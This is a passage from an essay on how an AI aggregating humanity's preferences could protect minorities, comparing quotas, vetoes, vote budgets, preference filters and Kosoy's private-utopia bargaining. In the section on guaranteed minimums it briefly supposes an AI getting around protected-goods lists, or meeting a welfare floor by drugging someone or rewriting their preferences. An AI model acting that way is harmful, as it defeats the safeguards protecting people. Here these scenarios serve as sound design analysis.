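A designer who can't find a good fallback can still make proposals harder to pass. If Ada's delegate needs four votes instead of three, she can leave out only one neighbour, and if she needs all five, she can leave out nobody. But a parliament that needs more votes may take longer to agree, or never agree.

### What a high quota costs

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock described this trade-off in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They imagine someone who must choose a voting rule before knowing which decisions will come up, and who faces two kinds of cost. External costs are the person's losses from other people's decisions, such as a tax for a road they never use. These costs fall as the quota rises, and reach zero at unanimity, because nobody willingly consents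 to their own loss. Decision costs are the time and effort spent reaching agreement. They rise with the quota, steeply near unanimity, because a member whose vote is indispensable can hold out for most of the gain. The best quota minimises the sum of the two costs.

Buchanan and Tullock observe in *The Costs of Decision-Making* that dictatorship would be the best rule if only decision costs mattered. They also find nothing special about a simple majority. They expect a sensible person to want different quotas for different decisions, with near-unanimity for any that could take away people's property or rights.

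Suppose that everyone a coalition leaves out loses L. With n delegates and a quota of q, a person who is equally likely to end up in any position has an expected loss of

L × (n − q) / n.

If L has no limit, this expected loss has no limit either, unless q equals n. That is a reason to require unanimity, but Buchanan and Tullock thought that the bargaining costs of unanimity "might approach infinity in groups of substantial size". An alternative is to limit L. They note that people can accept a lower quota when the rules make it harder for a government to single anyone out.

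Their argument assumes that nobody can predict which side they will be on. They concede that it has little relevance to a society with permanent racial, religious or class coalitions, one of which holds the advantage when the rules are written. A quota that minimises the average person's costs may be terrible for a fixed minority, whose members know they will bear most of those costs.

In *An experimental investigation of the calculus of consent*, Hoffer and Niederjohn (2025) let 17 groups of five students choose their own quotas. Each group then had to agree on a point on a grid. Members lost money in proportion to that point's distance from their own ideal, and the group paid a fee for every vote the proposer collected. On average, students wanted a quota of 2.2 votes when distance cost little and votes cost a lot, and 3.7 when the reverse was true, as the theory predicts. No group chose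 unanimity. However, nobody could lose money overall, so the students weren't choosing a rule for decisions that could ruin them.

### Fewer people left out, but no smaller losses

In the closed-rule model, a proposer needs q − 1 other votes and can leave out the remaining n − q people. The table gives the results for the five neighbours when their delegates are perfectly patient and value a gamble at its average payoff.

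| Votes needed | People left out | Another delegate's chance of joining the coalition | Proposer's gain if only water is at stake | Proposer's gain if each outsider can lose 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 50% | 60 | 2,060 |
| 4 | 1 | 75% | 40 | 1,040 |
| 5 | 0 | 100% | 20 | 20 |

Raising the quota from three to four cuts the number of victims from two to one, but that one still loses 1,000 units. Among 8 billion people, a two-thirds quota can leave out about 2.7 billion, a 90% quota 800 million, and a 99% quota 80 million. An agenda setter who can make several proposals in a row can expropriate all of them under any quota short of unanimity.

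When the neighbours divide a burden, a higher quota can even hurt the worst-off person. Under majority rule, the most equal division of the toxic silt gave nobody more than 30 of the 100 loads. If Ada's delegate needs four votes, three partners take 20 loads each and the last person takes 40. Only unanimity reduces the largest burden to 20.

A high quota is more useful to a large fixed minority, which can block any proposal if it has more than n − q votes and its delegates vote together. Under a 60% quota, Cederborg's 51% majority could no longer torture the other 49% on its own. But it would need only nine more votes in every hundred, and it could offer to spare whoever supplied them. All 49 would be safe if they all refused. However, anyone who expects others to accept has a reason to accept first, which would leave the other 40 unprotected.

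### What people do when everyone must agree

In theory, unanimity needn't cause delay. If every delegate must consent, the proposer in the closed-rule model offers each of the others just enough to win their vote, and they accept at once. When delegates are perfectly patient, everyone gets an equal share.

Miller and Vanberg, in *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, tested this with 48 students at Oxford. Groups of three divided £20, which shrank by 10% after each failed round. Some groups needed two votes to pass a proposal (majority rule) and others needed all three (unanimity). In the last 10 of the 15 games, more than 75% of majority-rule proposals gave one person nothing. Under unanimity, almost every proposal gave everyone at least 30%.

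This protection made agreement harder to reach. In the first round, 87% of proposals passed under majority rule but only 70% under unanimity, partly because unanimity required one more person to agree. Individuals were also more likely to refuse an offer under unanimity. When offered roughly what they could expect from another round, 64% refused, compared with 48% under majority rule. Miller and Vanberg suggest that people under majority rule accept poor offers because they fear being left out of the next coalition, a fear that unanimity removes.

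The delay doesn't depend on taking turns. Tremewan and Vanberg (2018), in *Voting rules in multilateral bargaining*, put 105 people in Vienna into groups of three to divide money on a screen. Anyone could click on any division at any time, and the game ended once enough members had stayed on the same division for five seconds. The pot started at €30 and shrank by 10% every 10 seconds.

| | Majority | Unanimity |
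|---|---|---|
| Average time to agree | 8 seconds | 24 seconds |
| Money lost to delay | 4% | 15% |
| Most common agreement | Two equal shares, nothing for the third person (50%) | Three equal shares (90%) |
| Agreements that left someone with nothing | 72% | 1 out of 191 |

The average player received 32% of the original pot under majority rule and 28% under unanimity, but unanimity almost eliminated the roughly one-in-four chance of getting nothing under majority rule. Anyone who depends on their share would probably prefer unanimity.

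A veto lets one inactive person block everyone else, and it protects only people who are willing to use it. Two unusual games illustrate these limits. In one, a player never clicked on anything, and the group failed to agree in the three minutes allowed. In the other, after nearly two minutes of deadlock, a player proposed that the other two split the money, and they agreed.

Buchanan and Tullock expected the added difficulty of reaching unanimous rather than majority agreement to grow with the size of the group. *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining* (Miller and Vanberg, 2014) compared groups of three and seven. Under majority rule, the share of first-round proposals that passed fell from 88% in the small groups to 75% in the large ones. Under unanimity, it fell from 74% to 67%. Larger groups rejected more first-round proposals under both rules, but the gap between the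 rules didn't widen.

A result from seven voters may not hold for 8 billion people. If the six voters other than the proposer each decided independently, a 67% success rate would mean that each accepted about 93.5% of the time. At that acceptance rate, 100 delegates would pass only about one proposal in 700. Proposers in a larger group might make better offers, but each voter would have to accept almost every time for proposals to pass regularly.

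### When a veto makes the whole group richer

Delay can benefit a group if waiting might increase what there is to share. In *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty*, Agranov, Eraslan and Tergiman (2023) had 288 students in San Diego bargain in groups of three. In one version, a group started with $24. If it didn't agree, there was a 20% chance that the game would end with nothing. Otherwise, the next pot was equally likely to be $24 or $48. A group that held out for $48 would get about $32 on average, so waiting was better than sharing the first $24.

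A majority may settle for $24 anyway. Suppose the students expect future groups to accept whatever pot comes up. Each then expects a third of $36, or $12, from waiting, which the risk of the game ending reduces to $9.60. Under majority rule, a proposer can pay one partner $9.60 and keep $14.40, which is more than waiting is worth. Under unanimity, the proposer has to pay both partners $9.60 and keeps only $4.80, so it is better to wait. The majority settles early because the third person, who gets nothing, bears much of the cost.

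| Size of the larger pot | Small pots passed up under majority rule | Small pots passed up under unanimity |
|---|---|---|
| $48 | 54% | 80% |
| $96 | 73% | 95% |

Much of the difference came from how people voted. When a proposer in the $48 version tried to divide the small pot, majority-rule groups rejected the proposal 7% of the time and unanimity groups 58% of the time. In almost half of the unanimity groups' rejections, only one member voted no. Unanimity groups also shared almost every pot equally.

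Unanimity is therefore not always the less efficient rule. An AI parliament might be in a similar position if it could postpone an irreversible choice until it had better options. But in this experiment, everyone could gain from waiting, and nobody wanted the others to lose.

### When only some people have a veto

A designer could reduce delay by giving vetoes to only a few people, such as those most at risk. But veto holders can sometimes use their vetoes to take everything for themselves, rather than just to block bad decisions.

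Nunnari (2021), in *Dynamic legislative bargaining with veto power*, studies three people who divide a fixed amount in every period. A randomly chosen person proposes a division, which needs the votes of the veto holder and at least one other person. If it fails, the previous division stays in force. Nunnari finds an equilibrium in which the veto holder's share approaches the whole amount over time, whatever the starting division and however patient the players are.

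Suppose that Ada has the veto and 40 units of water, Bo has 60, and Carl has none. When Ada's delegate proposes, she needs only the cheaper of the other two votes. Carl's delegate won't vote for a tiny gift, because any increase in Ada's share is permanent and leaves less for Carl to take from Bo later. The smallest share he will accept is

60 × d / (3 − 2d),

where d is again the discount factor. With d = 0.75, this is 30 units, so Ada ends up with 70, Carl with 30 and Bo with none. The next time Ada's delegate proposes, Bo's delegate accepts 15 units, and Ada has 85. After that she has 92.5. When Bo's or Carl's delegate proposes, he can take only what the other one has, because Ada's delegate will veto any cut in her share. More patient delegates charge more for their votes, which slows Ada down but doesn't stop her.

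Nunnari tested the model with 96 students in San Diego. Once veto holders had at least two thirds of the money, they stayed above that level from one round to the next about 97% of the time. But roughly equal divisions lasted much longer than the theory predicted, especially in groups where the game was less likely to end each round. Nunnari also acknowledges other equilibria in which patient players without a veto keep something. In Diermeier and colleagues' model, for example, where wealth comes in indivisible blocks, such players protected one another.

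In Nunnari's model, a veto holder who cannot make proposals keeps exactly what they started with and never gains more. Yudkowsky's "Last Judge", who could reject the outcome of CEV but not rewrite it, has this safer kind of veto. A developer who could both reject outcomes and propose new ones would have the more dangerous kind.

### When everyone has a veto

If all 8 billion people have a veto, nobody can take everything by buying one other vote at a time. But a single refusal restores the fallback. The chance that everyone accepts reaches 50% only if each delegate's chance of refusing is at most about one in 11.5 billion.

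Idealised delegates might avoid the refusals that come from bluffing or misjudging what others will accept. But when no available deal beats the fallback for everyone, as with Cederborg's fanatic and heretic, better negotiators can't solve the problem.

A designer could set the quota slightly below unanimity so that a few stubborn people can't stop everything. With a quota of 99.9999%, the parliament could overrule up to 8,000 people. Those people might be fanatics who object to others being left in peace, but they might also be heretics who object to being tortured, because the quota applies regardless of why people object.

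### Vetoes for groups

Another compromise is to give vetoes to groups. Suppose Dina and Emil belong to a religious minority, and no proposal can pass if both of their delegates object. Ada's delegate can offer Dina 20 units for her delegate's vote and still leave Emil with nothing. If either of them could block a proposal alone, they would have individual vetoes. A group veto protects the members who control the group's decision, and they may not include the weakest.

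Someone also has to define the groups. Members of the Northern Ireland Assembly designate themselves as unionist, nationalist or other, and some decisions need substantial support from both unionists and nationalists. Members who choose "other" have no equivalent protection. If the designers of an AI parliament listed the protected groups, they would be deciding in advance whose disagreements mattered.

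Letting people form their own groups avoids this, but then fanatics can form one too. If a group can be as small as one person, everyone has a veto again. A minimum size leaves smaller minorities unprotected. Giving vetoes to only some groups creates the danger Nunnari describes if those groups can also make proposals.

### Saving votes for what matters most

Vote budgets give everyone the same number of votes but let them use more on some issues than on others. A minority can therefore concentrate its votes on what it cares about most, without anyone having to decide who counts as a minority.

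*Minorities and Storable Votes* (Casella, Palfrey and Riezman, 2008) gives an example with 100 citizens. A majority of 55 wants three proposals to pass, and the other 45 want all three to fail. The table gives the value of winning each issue.

| Issue | Value to each of the 55 | Value to each of the 45 | Total for the majority | Total for the minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 165 | 45 |
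| 2 | 2 | 2 | 110 | 90 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 55 | 135 |

Under simple majority rule, the majority of 55 wins every issue, for a total value of 330. If the minority won only issue 3, the total would rise to 410. Vote trading can't produce that outcome, because the majority already wins everything and has no reason to trade.

Suppose instead that each citizen has three votes to divide among the issues, which gives the majority 165 votes and the minority 135. If the majority spreads its votes evenly, it casts 55 on each issue, and the minority can win issue 3 by putting all its votes there. The majority could prevent this by casting 136 votes on issue 3, but it would then have only 29 left for the issues it cares about more. Since it can't be sure where the minority will concentrate its votes, it may well concede issue 3.

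In the full system, called storable votes, decisions come one after another, and each voter has one vote per decision plus a stock of bonus votes. Casella and colleagues tested it with 167 students at Caltech, UCLA and Princeton. Most committees had three members on one side and two on the other. Each committee voted on two proposals. Each member had two bonus votes, and a random draw set how much each proposal was worth to them. Under simple majority rule, the smaller side would never have won.

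| How members of the same side valued a proposal | Decisions won by the two | Earnings of the two, compared with the three |
|---|---|---|
| Independently of one another | about 15% | 16–20% |
| Identically | 22–26% | 32–44% |

The committee as a whole lost some of the available gain when members' values were independent, and did about as well as under majority rule when their values were identical.

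Studies of other designs found similar results. *Protecting Minorities in Binary Elections* (Casella, Ehrenberg and colleagues, 2008) used people's reported preferences to simulate elections in which each voter had one bonus vote. A minority with especially intense preferences had a 15% to 30% chance of winning at least one contest. *Cumulative Voting Increases Minority Turnout and Representation* (Casella, Guo and Jiang, 2021) found in the laboratory that minorities also won more seats when voters could put several votes on one candidate.

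Even with these gains, the minority still lost most of the time. Storable votes don't guarantee that it will win even the issue it cares about most, because the majority has more votes in total and can win any single issue by casting enough of them on it.

### Making extra votes more expensive

Quadratic voting, which the economist Glen Weyl helped to popularise, also gives everyone a budget of credits, but each additional vote on an issue costs more than the last. One vote costs one credit, two cost four, three cost nine, and v votes cost v². The rising price encourages people to spread their votes in proportion to how much they care about each issue.

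If each citizen in the earlier example has 14 credits, members of the majority buy three votes on issue 1, two on issue 2 and one on issue 3, using all 14 credits (9 + 4 + 1). Members of the minority do the reverse. The votes then match the totals in the table, so the majority wins issues 1 and 2 and the minority wins issue 3, which is the result with the highest total value.

This protection depends on people voting in proportion to their preferences. If the majority's delegates knew how the minority would vote, they could coordinate to win all three issues for about 9.4 credits each. They can't do this safely without knowing, because the minority might put all its credits on one issue.

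The more separate issues there are, the harder it is for a coordinated majority to be sure of winning them all. Let the majority have M people and the minority m, with T issues to decide. If people can put all their ordinary votes on one issue, the majority can be sure of winning everything only when M > m × T. With quadratic voting, the condition is M > m × √T. This makes it harder for a small minority to win anything, because concentrating votes on one issue uses up more of each person's vote budget.

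| Minority's share of the population | Issues needed with freely divisible votes | Issues needed with quadratic voting |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | more than 3 | more than 9 |
| 10% | more than 9 | more than 81 |
| 1% | more than 99 | more than 9,801 |
| 1 in a million | about 1 million | about 1 trillion |

A coordinated majority can win every issue if there are fewer than this, but with more issues the minority has a chance of winning some. Neither system can do much to protect a single person among billions.

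### Why one big vote defeats a vote budget

A vote budget works by making the majority choose between issues, so it doesn't help when there is only one issue. Suppose the 100 citizens vote on the three proposals as a package, which is worth 6 to each member of the majority and −6 to each member of the minority. Everyone puts their whole budget on the package, and both systems become majority rule. The majority wins by 165 to 135 with three ordinary votes each, and by about 206 to 168 with 14 credits each.

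Parliamentary CEV's vote on a successor AI is a single package of this kind, so a vote budget would give a minority no protection against a solid majority. Splitting the package into separate questions could restore the protection but would also bring back the cycles that the single vote was meant to avoid. Whoever defined the questions could also weaken the minority by bundling its most important issue with one the majority cared about.

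Even with many issues to vote on, a vote budget doesn't protect a minority if the two sides disagree about only one of them. In Cederborg's example, the 51% would barely mind giving up the torture of the other 49%. But if the 49% don't oppose anything else the majority wants, the majority can put all its votes on torture. To be protected, the minority has to be a credible threat on other issues that the majority cares about more.

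Vote budgets can also help people who want to hurt others. Suppose the five neighbours vote on ten issues and have ten votes each. Bo and Carl put all 20 of their votes on flooding Emil's house, and Emil puts all 10 of his on stopping them. Ada and Dina also oppose the flood, but they care more about other issues and each use only one vote here. Emil loses 20 to 12, although he would have won an ordinary majority vote by three to two.

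### What each rule guarantees

The rules differ most in what they guarantee to a person whom everyone else is willing to sacrifice. Of the rules in the table, only unanimity guarantees something to every such person, and how much that protects them depends on the fallback.

| Rule | What the worst-off person is sure of | What it assumes if it is to protect people |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | Only the loss floor | Majorities shift, or their members care about those they outvote |
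| Higher quota, short of unanimity | Only the loss floor, though fewer people can end up there | The minority is large enough to block proposals and sticks together |
| Veto for some people | The status quo for veto holders, the loss floor for everyone else | Veto holders can't make proposals, or choose not to exploit the others |
| Veto for each group | Only the loss floor, unless the person can make their group use its veto | Someone has defined the right groups, and each group protects its own members |
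| Unanimity | Their own fallback | The fallback is tolerable, and people will use their vetoes |
| Storable votes | Only the loss floor, with some chance of winning an important issue | There are many separate issues, and the majority would rather use its votes elsewhere |
| Quadratic voting | Only the loss floor, with some chance of winning an important issue | The same, with many more issues if the minority is small and the majority coordinates |

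## Limits on what the delegates may decide about a person

A designer can keep the voting rule and try to raise the loss floor by taking some decisions away from the delegates. The rules can restrict which outcomes delegates may choose or which wishes they may act on. Both kinds of limit can apply under any quota.

### What a guaranteed minimum has to guarantee

Suppose the rules guarantee each of the five neighbours 10 of the 100 units of water, which leaves 50 to bargain over. In the closed-rule model with perfectly patient delegates, the proposer takes 60% of those 50 units and two partners take 20% each. If Ada's delegate proposes and partners with Bo's and Carl's, Ada ends up with 40 units, Bo and Carl with 20 each, and Dina and Emil with 10 each instead of none. A minimum of 20 would leave nothing to bargain over. Even the minimum of 10 can't be met if a drought leaves only 40 units,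 because five people would need 50.

A coalition could respect this minimum and still ruin Emil by taking his pump or his house, because a minimum measured in water protects only water. A minimum measured in money would be little use if the coalition sets the price of water. The designer could list more protected goods, but a capable AI acting for a hostile majority could look for something missing from the list.

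A floor measured in happiness covers everything at once, but an AI could satisfy it by taking Emil's home and drugging him until he didn't mind. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi objects to happiness as a measure because people want real success, love and respect, not just the belief that they have them. He would judge Emil's interests by Emil's informed preferences, meaning what Emil would prefer if he had all the relevant information and made full use of it. Harsanyi mentions Sigmund Freud, who refused strong painkillers in his last illness because he would rather think clearly in torment, a choice that a limit on pain would have overruled.

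A better floor might compare whole lives, so that no decision could leave Emil with a life he would, if fully informed, consider worse than living in his present house with 10 units of water. This floor doesn't require comparing Emil's welfare with Ada's, and it protects his children and his reputation if he cares about them. The comparison has to use the preferences Emil had before the AI acted, because otherwise the AI could meet the floor by changing his preferences so that he didn't mind having too little water.

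But a fanatic might consider any world with contented heretics worse than thirst, and then no outcome could meet both his floor and the heretics'. Harsanyi notes that several philosophers would count only preferences about conditions that significantly affect a person's own life, including family and close friends. He wasn't sure this restriction was necessary, since sensible people give remote matters little weight. But fanatics give them great weight, so a floor for everybody would need the restriction.

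Harsanyi also acknowledges that nobody can observe informed preferences directly, and that whoever estimates them must rely on their own information. The floor would therefore protect Emil only as well as the AI estimated his informed preferences.

### Burdens that fall on everyone alike

Another approach is to make a majority bear whatever it imposes on others. Buchanan and Congleton, in *Politics by Principle, Not Interest*, argue that unconstrained majorities will benefit their own members by making others worse off. They propose a generality principle, a constitutional rule that forbids majorities from treating people or groups differently.

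Suppose each neighbour has 20 units and Ada's delegate wants to take Dina's and Emil's. Under a strict version of the principle, the delegate would have to take the same amount from everyone and share the proceeds equally. Taking 20 units from each neighbour raises 100 and gives 20 back to each, so Ada gains nothing. She can gain only from something worth more than the units spent on it, such as a repair that takes 5 units from each neighbour and saves each of them 8. The principle would also send 20 of the 100 loads of toxic silt to each neighbour, however the delegates voted.

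A burden imposed equally on everyone can still harm some people more than others. Suppose Ada, Bo and Carl each have a private well that yields 15 units, and Dina and Emil have no well.

| Proposal | Water for Ada, Bo and Carl, each | Water for Dina and Emil, each | Does it treat everyone alike? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the present division | 35 | 20 | Yes |
| Give Dina's and Emil's water to the other three | 48.3 | 0 | No |
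| Take 15 units from everyone to fill a boating lake open to all | 20 | 5 | Yes |

Ada, Bo and Carl might well think a lake is worth 15 units of water, since they would still have 20 each. Dina and Emil could use the lake too, but they would be thirsty. A majority that wanted to drive Dina and Emil out could propose the lake for that purpose without mentioning them.

The principle can also prevent a majority from helping someone. If Emil needs 30 units because of an illness, a strict rule of equal shares forbids giving him 10 extra. In the preface to his book with Congleton, Buchanan objects to sorting citizens into the deserving and the undeserving based on somebody's supposedly superior wisdom. His worry is reasonable, but any exception for illness requires some sorting. Equalizing burdens in terms of welfare instead of water would allow for Emil's illness, but somebody would then have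 to compare people's welfare, as they would when adding up utilities.

A hostile majority can also write its hostility into a general law. "Anyone who practises heresy will suffer" applies to everyone, including a fanatic who later has doubts. To block such a law, the designer has to decide which distinctions between people laws may make.

### Refusing to count malice

Harsanyi defended adding up people's utilities, but he excluded sadism, envy, resentment and malice from the total, even when they would survive full information and careful thought. He thought people's obligations to one another rest on goodwill and sympathy, and goodwill towards Bo gives nobody a reason to help him hurt Emil out of spite. Harsanyi would therefore ignore Bo's wish to see Emil's house flooded, while giving Bo's wishes about his own water and health the same weight as anyone else's.

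When the AI rescaled everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 1, hurting Emil won by 2 to 1. If it excludes Bo's and Carl's malice, the total for hurting him falls to zero.

Malicious wishes are hard to define. Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* describes laboratory games in which people pay to make others worse off, and distinguishes this spite from punishing someone for breaking a social norm. Cederborg's fanatics believe that heretics have broken the most important norm, so a filter that removed only spite would leave their wishes in place. Removing every wish to see someone suffer might also remove a victim's wish to see an attacker punished.

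Harsanyi later proposed a broader filter that would leave all external preferences, which concern other people's lives, out of the social total. Nobody would then have to tell malice from justice, but kindness would no longer count either. Emil would still have his own delegate, but animals and future people may have none and depend entirely on other people's concern, which this filter excludes.

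A separate argument for leaving out kindness is that counting pure concern for others means counting some people's welfare more than once, as Ng (1999) points out in *Utility, informed preference, or happiness*. If Ada and Carl care about Dina and nobody cares about Emil, Dina's welfare is counted three times and Emil's once. Ng would still count the happiness Ada feels when Dina does well, because that is part of Ada's own welfare.

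Heath (1988), in *Von Neumann/Morgenstern Decision Making and Harsanyi's Theory of Justice*, objects to filtering preferences at all. He was criticizing Harsanyi's related idea of replacing people's actual preferences with their "true" ones. Heath argues that an observer who does this has to decide which version of a person to believe, and can do so only by the observer's own standards. He asks whether people who refused a reasonable price for their land would have to sell, and whether visits to the dentist would become compulsory.

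Heath's point about standards applies even more clearly to malice, since Harsanyi admits that a malicious preference may be a true one. Heath's worry about liberty applies less, because ignoring Bo's wish to flood Emil's house doesn't make Bo sell his land or see a dentist. The more serious limitation of ignoring malicious preferences is that a majority can ruin someone without malice. In the basic bargaining model, Ada's delegate left Emil with nothing because Ada wanted water.

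### Letting people reject wishes about themselves

Cederborg's proposal gives people some control over which preferences about them the AI counts. *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* describes a modified parliament that ignores any preference about a person whose wishes the AI combines, unless the preference is concern for that person's well-being or the person would approve of the AI taking it into account.

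The rule takes away the fanatics' leverage. Their delegates must ignore their wish to punish heretics, because it isn't concern for the heretics' well-being and the heretics don't approve of it. Suppose the fanatics would next prefer to have all the resources for themselves, which the heretics value at 0. With 1% fanatics, each heretic now expects 0.99 if talks fail, compared with about −9,999 before, so the heretics have no reason to accept even the lesser punishment.

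The rule also helps when a 51% majority would mildly like to hurt everyone else. The majority's delegates must ignore that wish, so they have no reason to prefer harm to mercy, while the delegates of the other 49% still have a strong reason to prefer mercy. But the majority could take the minority's property if it wanted that property for itself.

| Wish | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| Ada wants Emil to have clean water | Yes, as concern for his well-being |
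| Bo wants Emil's house flooded so that Emil suffers | No, unless Emil approves |
| Carl wants Emil as a chess partner | Yes, if Emil approves |
| Dina wants to cure Emil's drinking, which Emil enjoys | Probably, as concern, even though Emil objects |
| Ada wants the land that Emil's house stands on | It depends on whether the wish is about Emil or about land |

Dina's wish shows a gap in the rule. Concern for Emil counts even if he doesn't want it, so a majority that sincerely believed he would be happier with another religion could ask the AI to convert him. A fanatic might say that torment is good for a heretic's soul. Cederborg answers that any common-sense reading of "concern" would remove the threat to heretics. That seems right for torture but less certain for conversion. Judging Emil's well-being by his own informed preferences would narrow the gap. So would requiring his approval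 in every case, though he could then refuse help he badly needed.

### The argument against doing what a group wants

Cederborg draws a broader conclusion in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*. He argues that safety for individuals is incompatible with building an AI that does what a group wants, however the group reaches its decisions. The argument has five steps:

1. A very capable AI that wants to hurt Steve can do so through anything he cares about, and will be good at getting around constraints.
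2. Steve's safety therefore depends mainly on which preferences about him the AI adopts.
3. If billions of other people settle that question and Steve has no meaningful influence over it, he has no reason to expect the AI to want to help him and not hurt him.
4. A safe design must therefore give each person meaningful influence over which preferences about them the AI adopts. Cederborg abbreviates this condition SPADI, and considers it necessary but not sufficient.
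5. No AI that does what a group wants can meet this condition.

The claim about constraints is plausible for a list of protected goods. It is weaker if a floor is part of the AI's goal, since an AI whose goals include a decent life for Emil has no reason to look for loopholes. Cederborg's condition also works by changing the AI's goals, so a well-written floor can be defended in the same way.

Steve would also have some reason to expect help. Many people wish strangers well, and students in bargaining experiments often shared when they didn't have to. But he has reason to worry if his possible losses have no limit, because some aggregation rules give a few hostile people great power.

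Cederborg supports the claim with an analogy. An AI that does what a man named Gregg wants might destroy every cell in his body, because Gregg wants to exist as a computer upload. The AI wouldn't have misunderstood Gregg, since what is good for him can be bad for his cells. Cederborg argues that what a group wants can likewise be terrible for its members. The analogy is imperfect because cells have no wishes, while a group's decision is made up of its members' wishes, of which Steve's are a tiny part.

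Cederborg adds that a group has no will of its own until somebody chooses a rule for settling its disagreements. Gregg can object if an AI misreads Gregg, but there is no separate "humanity" that can object if an AI applies one voting rule to humanity instead of another. The result can be harmful even if nobody made a technical mistake.

The last step rests on an example in which Dave likes cracking his knuckles and wants to keep liking it. Billions of other people want him to stop liking it, and the AI can change him without side effects. Everyone feels equally strongly, and nobody disagrees about anything else. Everyone, including Dave, agrees that the will of the group is to stop the knuckle-cracking. Nobody has any view about personal autonomy or about whether an AI should do what groups want.

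This group wants the AI to change Dave, but an AI that gives Dave meaningful influence over preferences about him will leave him alone. So no AI can always do what a group wants and also give each person meaningful influence over preferences about them.

### What if the group believes in rights?

The example depends on nobody caring about autonomy, but many people do. If most of the people who dislike knuckle-cracking also believe that an AI should never change someone's personality without consent, an AI that does what they want will leave Dave alone.

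Cederborg would say this is a coincidence. If everyone wanted only cheesecake, an AI that served the group would act just like one built to make cheesecake, but it would still be a different kind of AI. Dave is safe in the revised example because other people believe in autonomy. His own influence is as small as before, so he would lose his protection if extrapolation weakened their belief.

But the delegates in parliamentary CEV could also limit their own power by voting for a successor AI that gives each person control over preferences about that person. That AI would meet Cederborg's condition even though the parliament that chose it did not. This could happen even in the knuckle-cracking case, but nobody can count on it, because the fanatics' delegates would have leverage over that vote too. A designer who wants everyone to have this protection has to build it in before the delegates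 negotiate.

The argument is therefore strong against unlimited group authority, but it doesn't rule out group decisions within limits. In Cederborg's modified parliament, delegates still bargain and vote. He no longer calls the result an AI that does what a group wants, but someone who wanted a parliament limited by individual rights could accept his condition and keep most of the procedure.

### When rights block what everybody wants

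The economist Amartya Sen thought that some choices should belong to the individual, such as whether to sleep on one's back or belly, whatever the majority prefers. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), Sen proved that even very modest rights of this kind can conflict with unanimous preference. Suppose a rule for ranking outcomes must work for any preferences people might have, rank one outcome above another whenever everyone prefers it, and let at least two people each have the final say over at least one pair of outcomes. Any such rule will sometimes rank outcomes in a circle.

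Futility Closet's *The Liberal Paradox* (2020) retells Sen's example. There is one copy of a scandalous book, and either Prude reads it, Lewd reads it, or nobody does.

| | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

If Lewd has the right to decide whether to read the book, Lewd reading it ranks above nobody reading it. If Prude has the same right, nobody reading it ranks above Prude reading it. Respecting both rights therefore means giving the book to Lewd. But both would rather Prude read it, Prude to keep it from Lewd and Lewd to enjoy shocking Prude.

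A filter on external preferences produces the same result. With their wishes about each other removed, Prude wants only to avoid the book and Lewd wants only to read it, so Lewd gets it. The filtered parliament has chosen an outcome that both people would replace. This is a small loss if the alternative is letting fanatics bargain over torture, but a designer can't promise both inviolable rights and every unanimous improvement.

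Later work has tried to weaken Sen's conditions. Saari and Petron (2019) interpret his circular rankings as signs that one person's choice causes trouble for somebody else. One of their solutions gives a person the final say only where the choice doesn't impose "strong negative externalities" on others. That would let Lewd read a book that slightly annoyed Prude. But heresy may upset a fanatic more than noise or smoke upsets most people, so somebody has to decide which kinds of upset count.

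According to the science blog Mapping Ignorance, the philosopher Hun Chung has proved that rights can still conflict with unanimous preference when people describe the same events differently. So Lewd and Prude may not avoid the conflict even if Lewd calls the choice reading and Prude calls it corruption.

Prude and Lewd could also make a deal in which Prude gives up the right not to read the book and Lewd promises not to read it. Both prefer this outcome. Cederborg's rule allows the deal because a preference about Prude counts if Prude approves. But approval given under pressure means little. Emil might approve of almost anything if Ada controlled his only source of water, so he needs a tolerable fallback before his consent can protect him.

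### A private world for each person

The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy has proposed a procedure that gives people such a fallback. Kosoy suggests a reasonable settlement should give each person at least a private utopia, as isolated from the others as that person wants. People who agree on how to live could share one. Nobody could simulate another existing person without that person's consent.

Such limits would remove many reasons for a majority to control a minority. Kosoy gives the example of a majority that is disgusted by gay sex and doesn't want it to happen anywhere. Kosoy would rather accept objectionable things happening far away than let other people control one's own life.

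The procedure starts by removing each person's interest in what others experience, an operation that Kosoy calls "denosing". Let xᵢ be everything that person i experiences, x₋ᵢ what everyone else experiences, and y anything else that matters. Person i's original utility uᵢ is replaced by

(Dᵢuᵢ)(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ, y) = the largest value of uᵢ(xᵢ, x′, y) over all possible experiences x′ of the others.

The bargaining treats each person as if other people's experiences were always exactly what that person would like. Suppose Bo gets 1 unit of utility from each unit of water and 30 more if Emil suffers. After the change, Bo is counted as getting the extra 30 whatever happens to Emil, so his delegate has no reason to bargain for Emil's suffering.

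The delegates bargain twice. In the first round they use the altered utilities, and everyone dies if talks fail. The result becomes the fallback for a second round, in which they use people's original utilities. Everyone can insist on at least as much as the first round gave them.

For Prude and Lewd, the first round gives the book to Lewd. Both prefer that Prude read it, so they can agree to that in the second round. Their rights set the starting point for trades. A heretic can likewise refuse any deal that involves punishment. The first-round result is always available, even if the fanatics hate it, so one stubborn person can't rule out every option, as one could in the debate over Pareto improvements.

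Kosoy's procedure still needs a way to rule out cruelty that takes place within a person's own experience. A critic imagined someone who wants to experience another person's suffering in every detail, which might require an exact copy of the sufferer inside their mind. Removing the person's interest in other people's experiences doesn't remove this wish, because the copy is part of their own experience. Kosoy hoped that a more rigorous theory would keep other users' minds out of everyone's private domain, but acknowledged that it was unclear whether it could.

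Another critic doubted that people would want to live apart, because competition for status is a large part of many people's lives. A person can't be admired by neighbours who have all left for worlds of their own. An AI could create new neighbours, but their interests would then need protection too.

### Where one person's life ends and another's begins

All these protections depend on the rule for deciding whom a wish is about. If a wish is about Emil only when it mentions him, Bo can ask the AI to raise the reservoir to a level that happens to flood Emil's house. But if any wish that affects Emil counts as being about him, almost every decision about the reservoir concerns all five neighbours, and each of them can block it.

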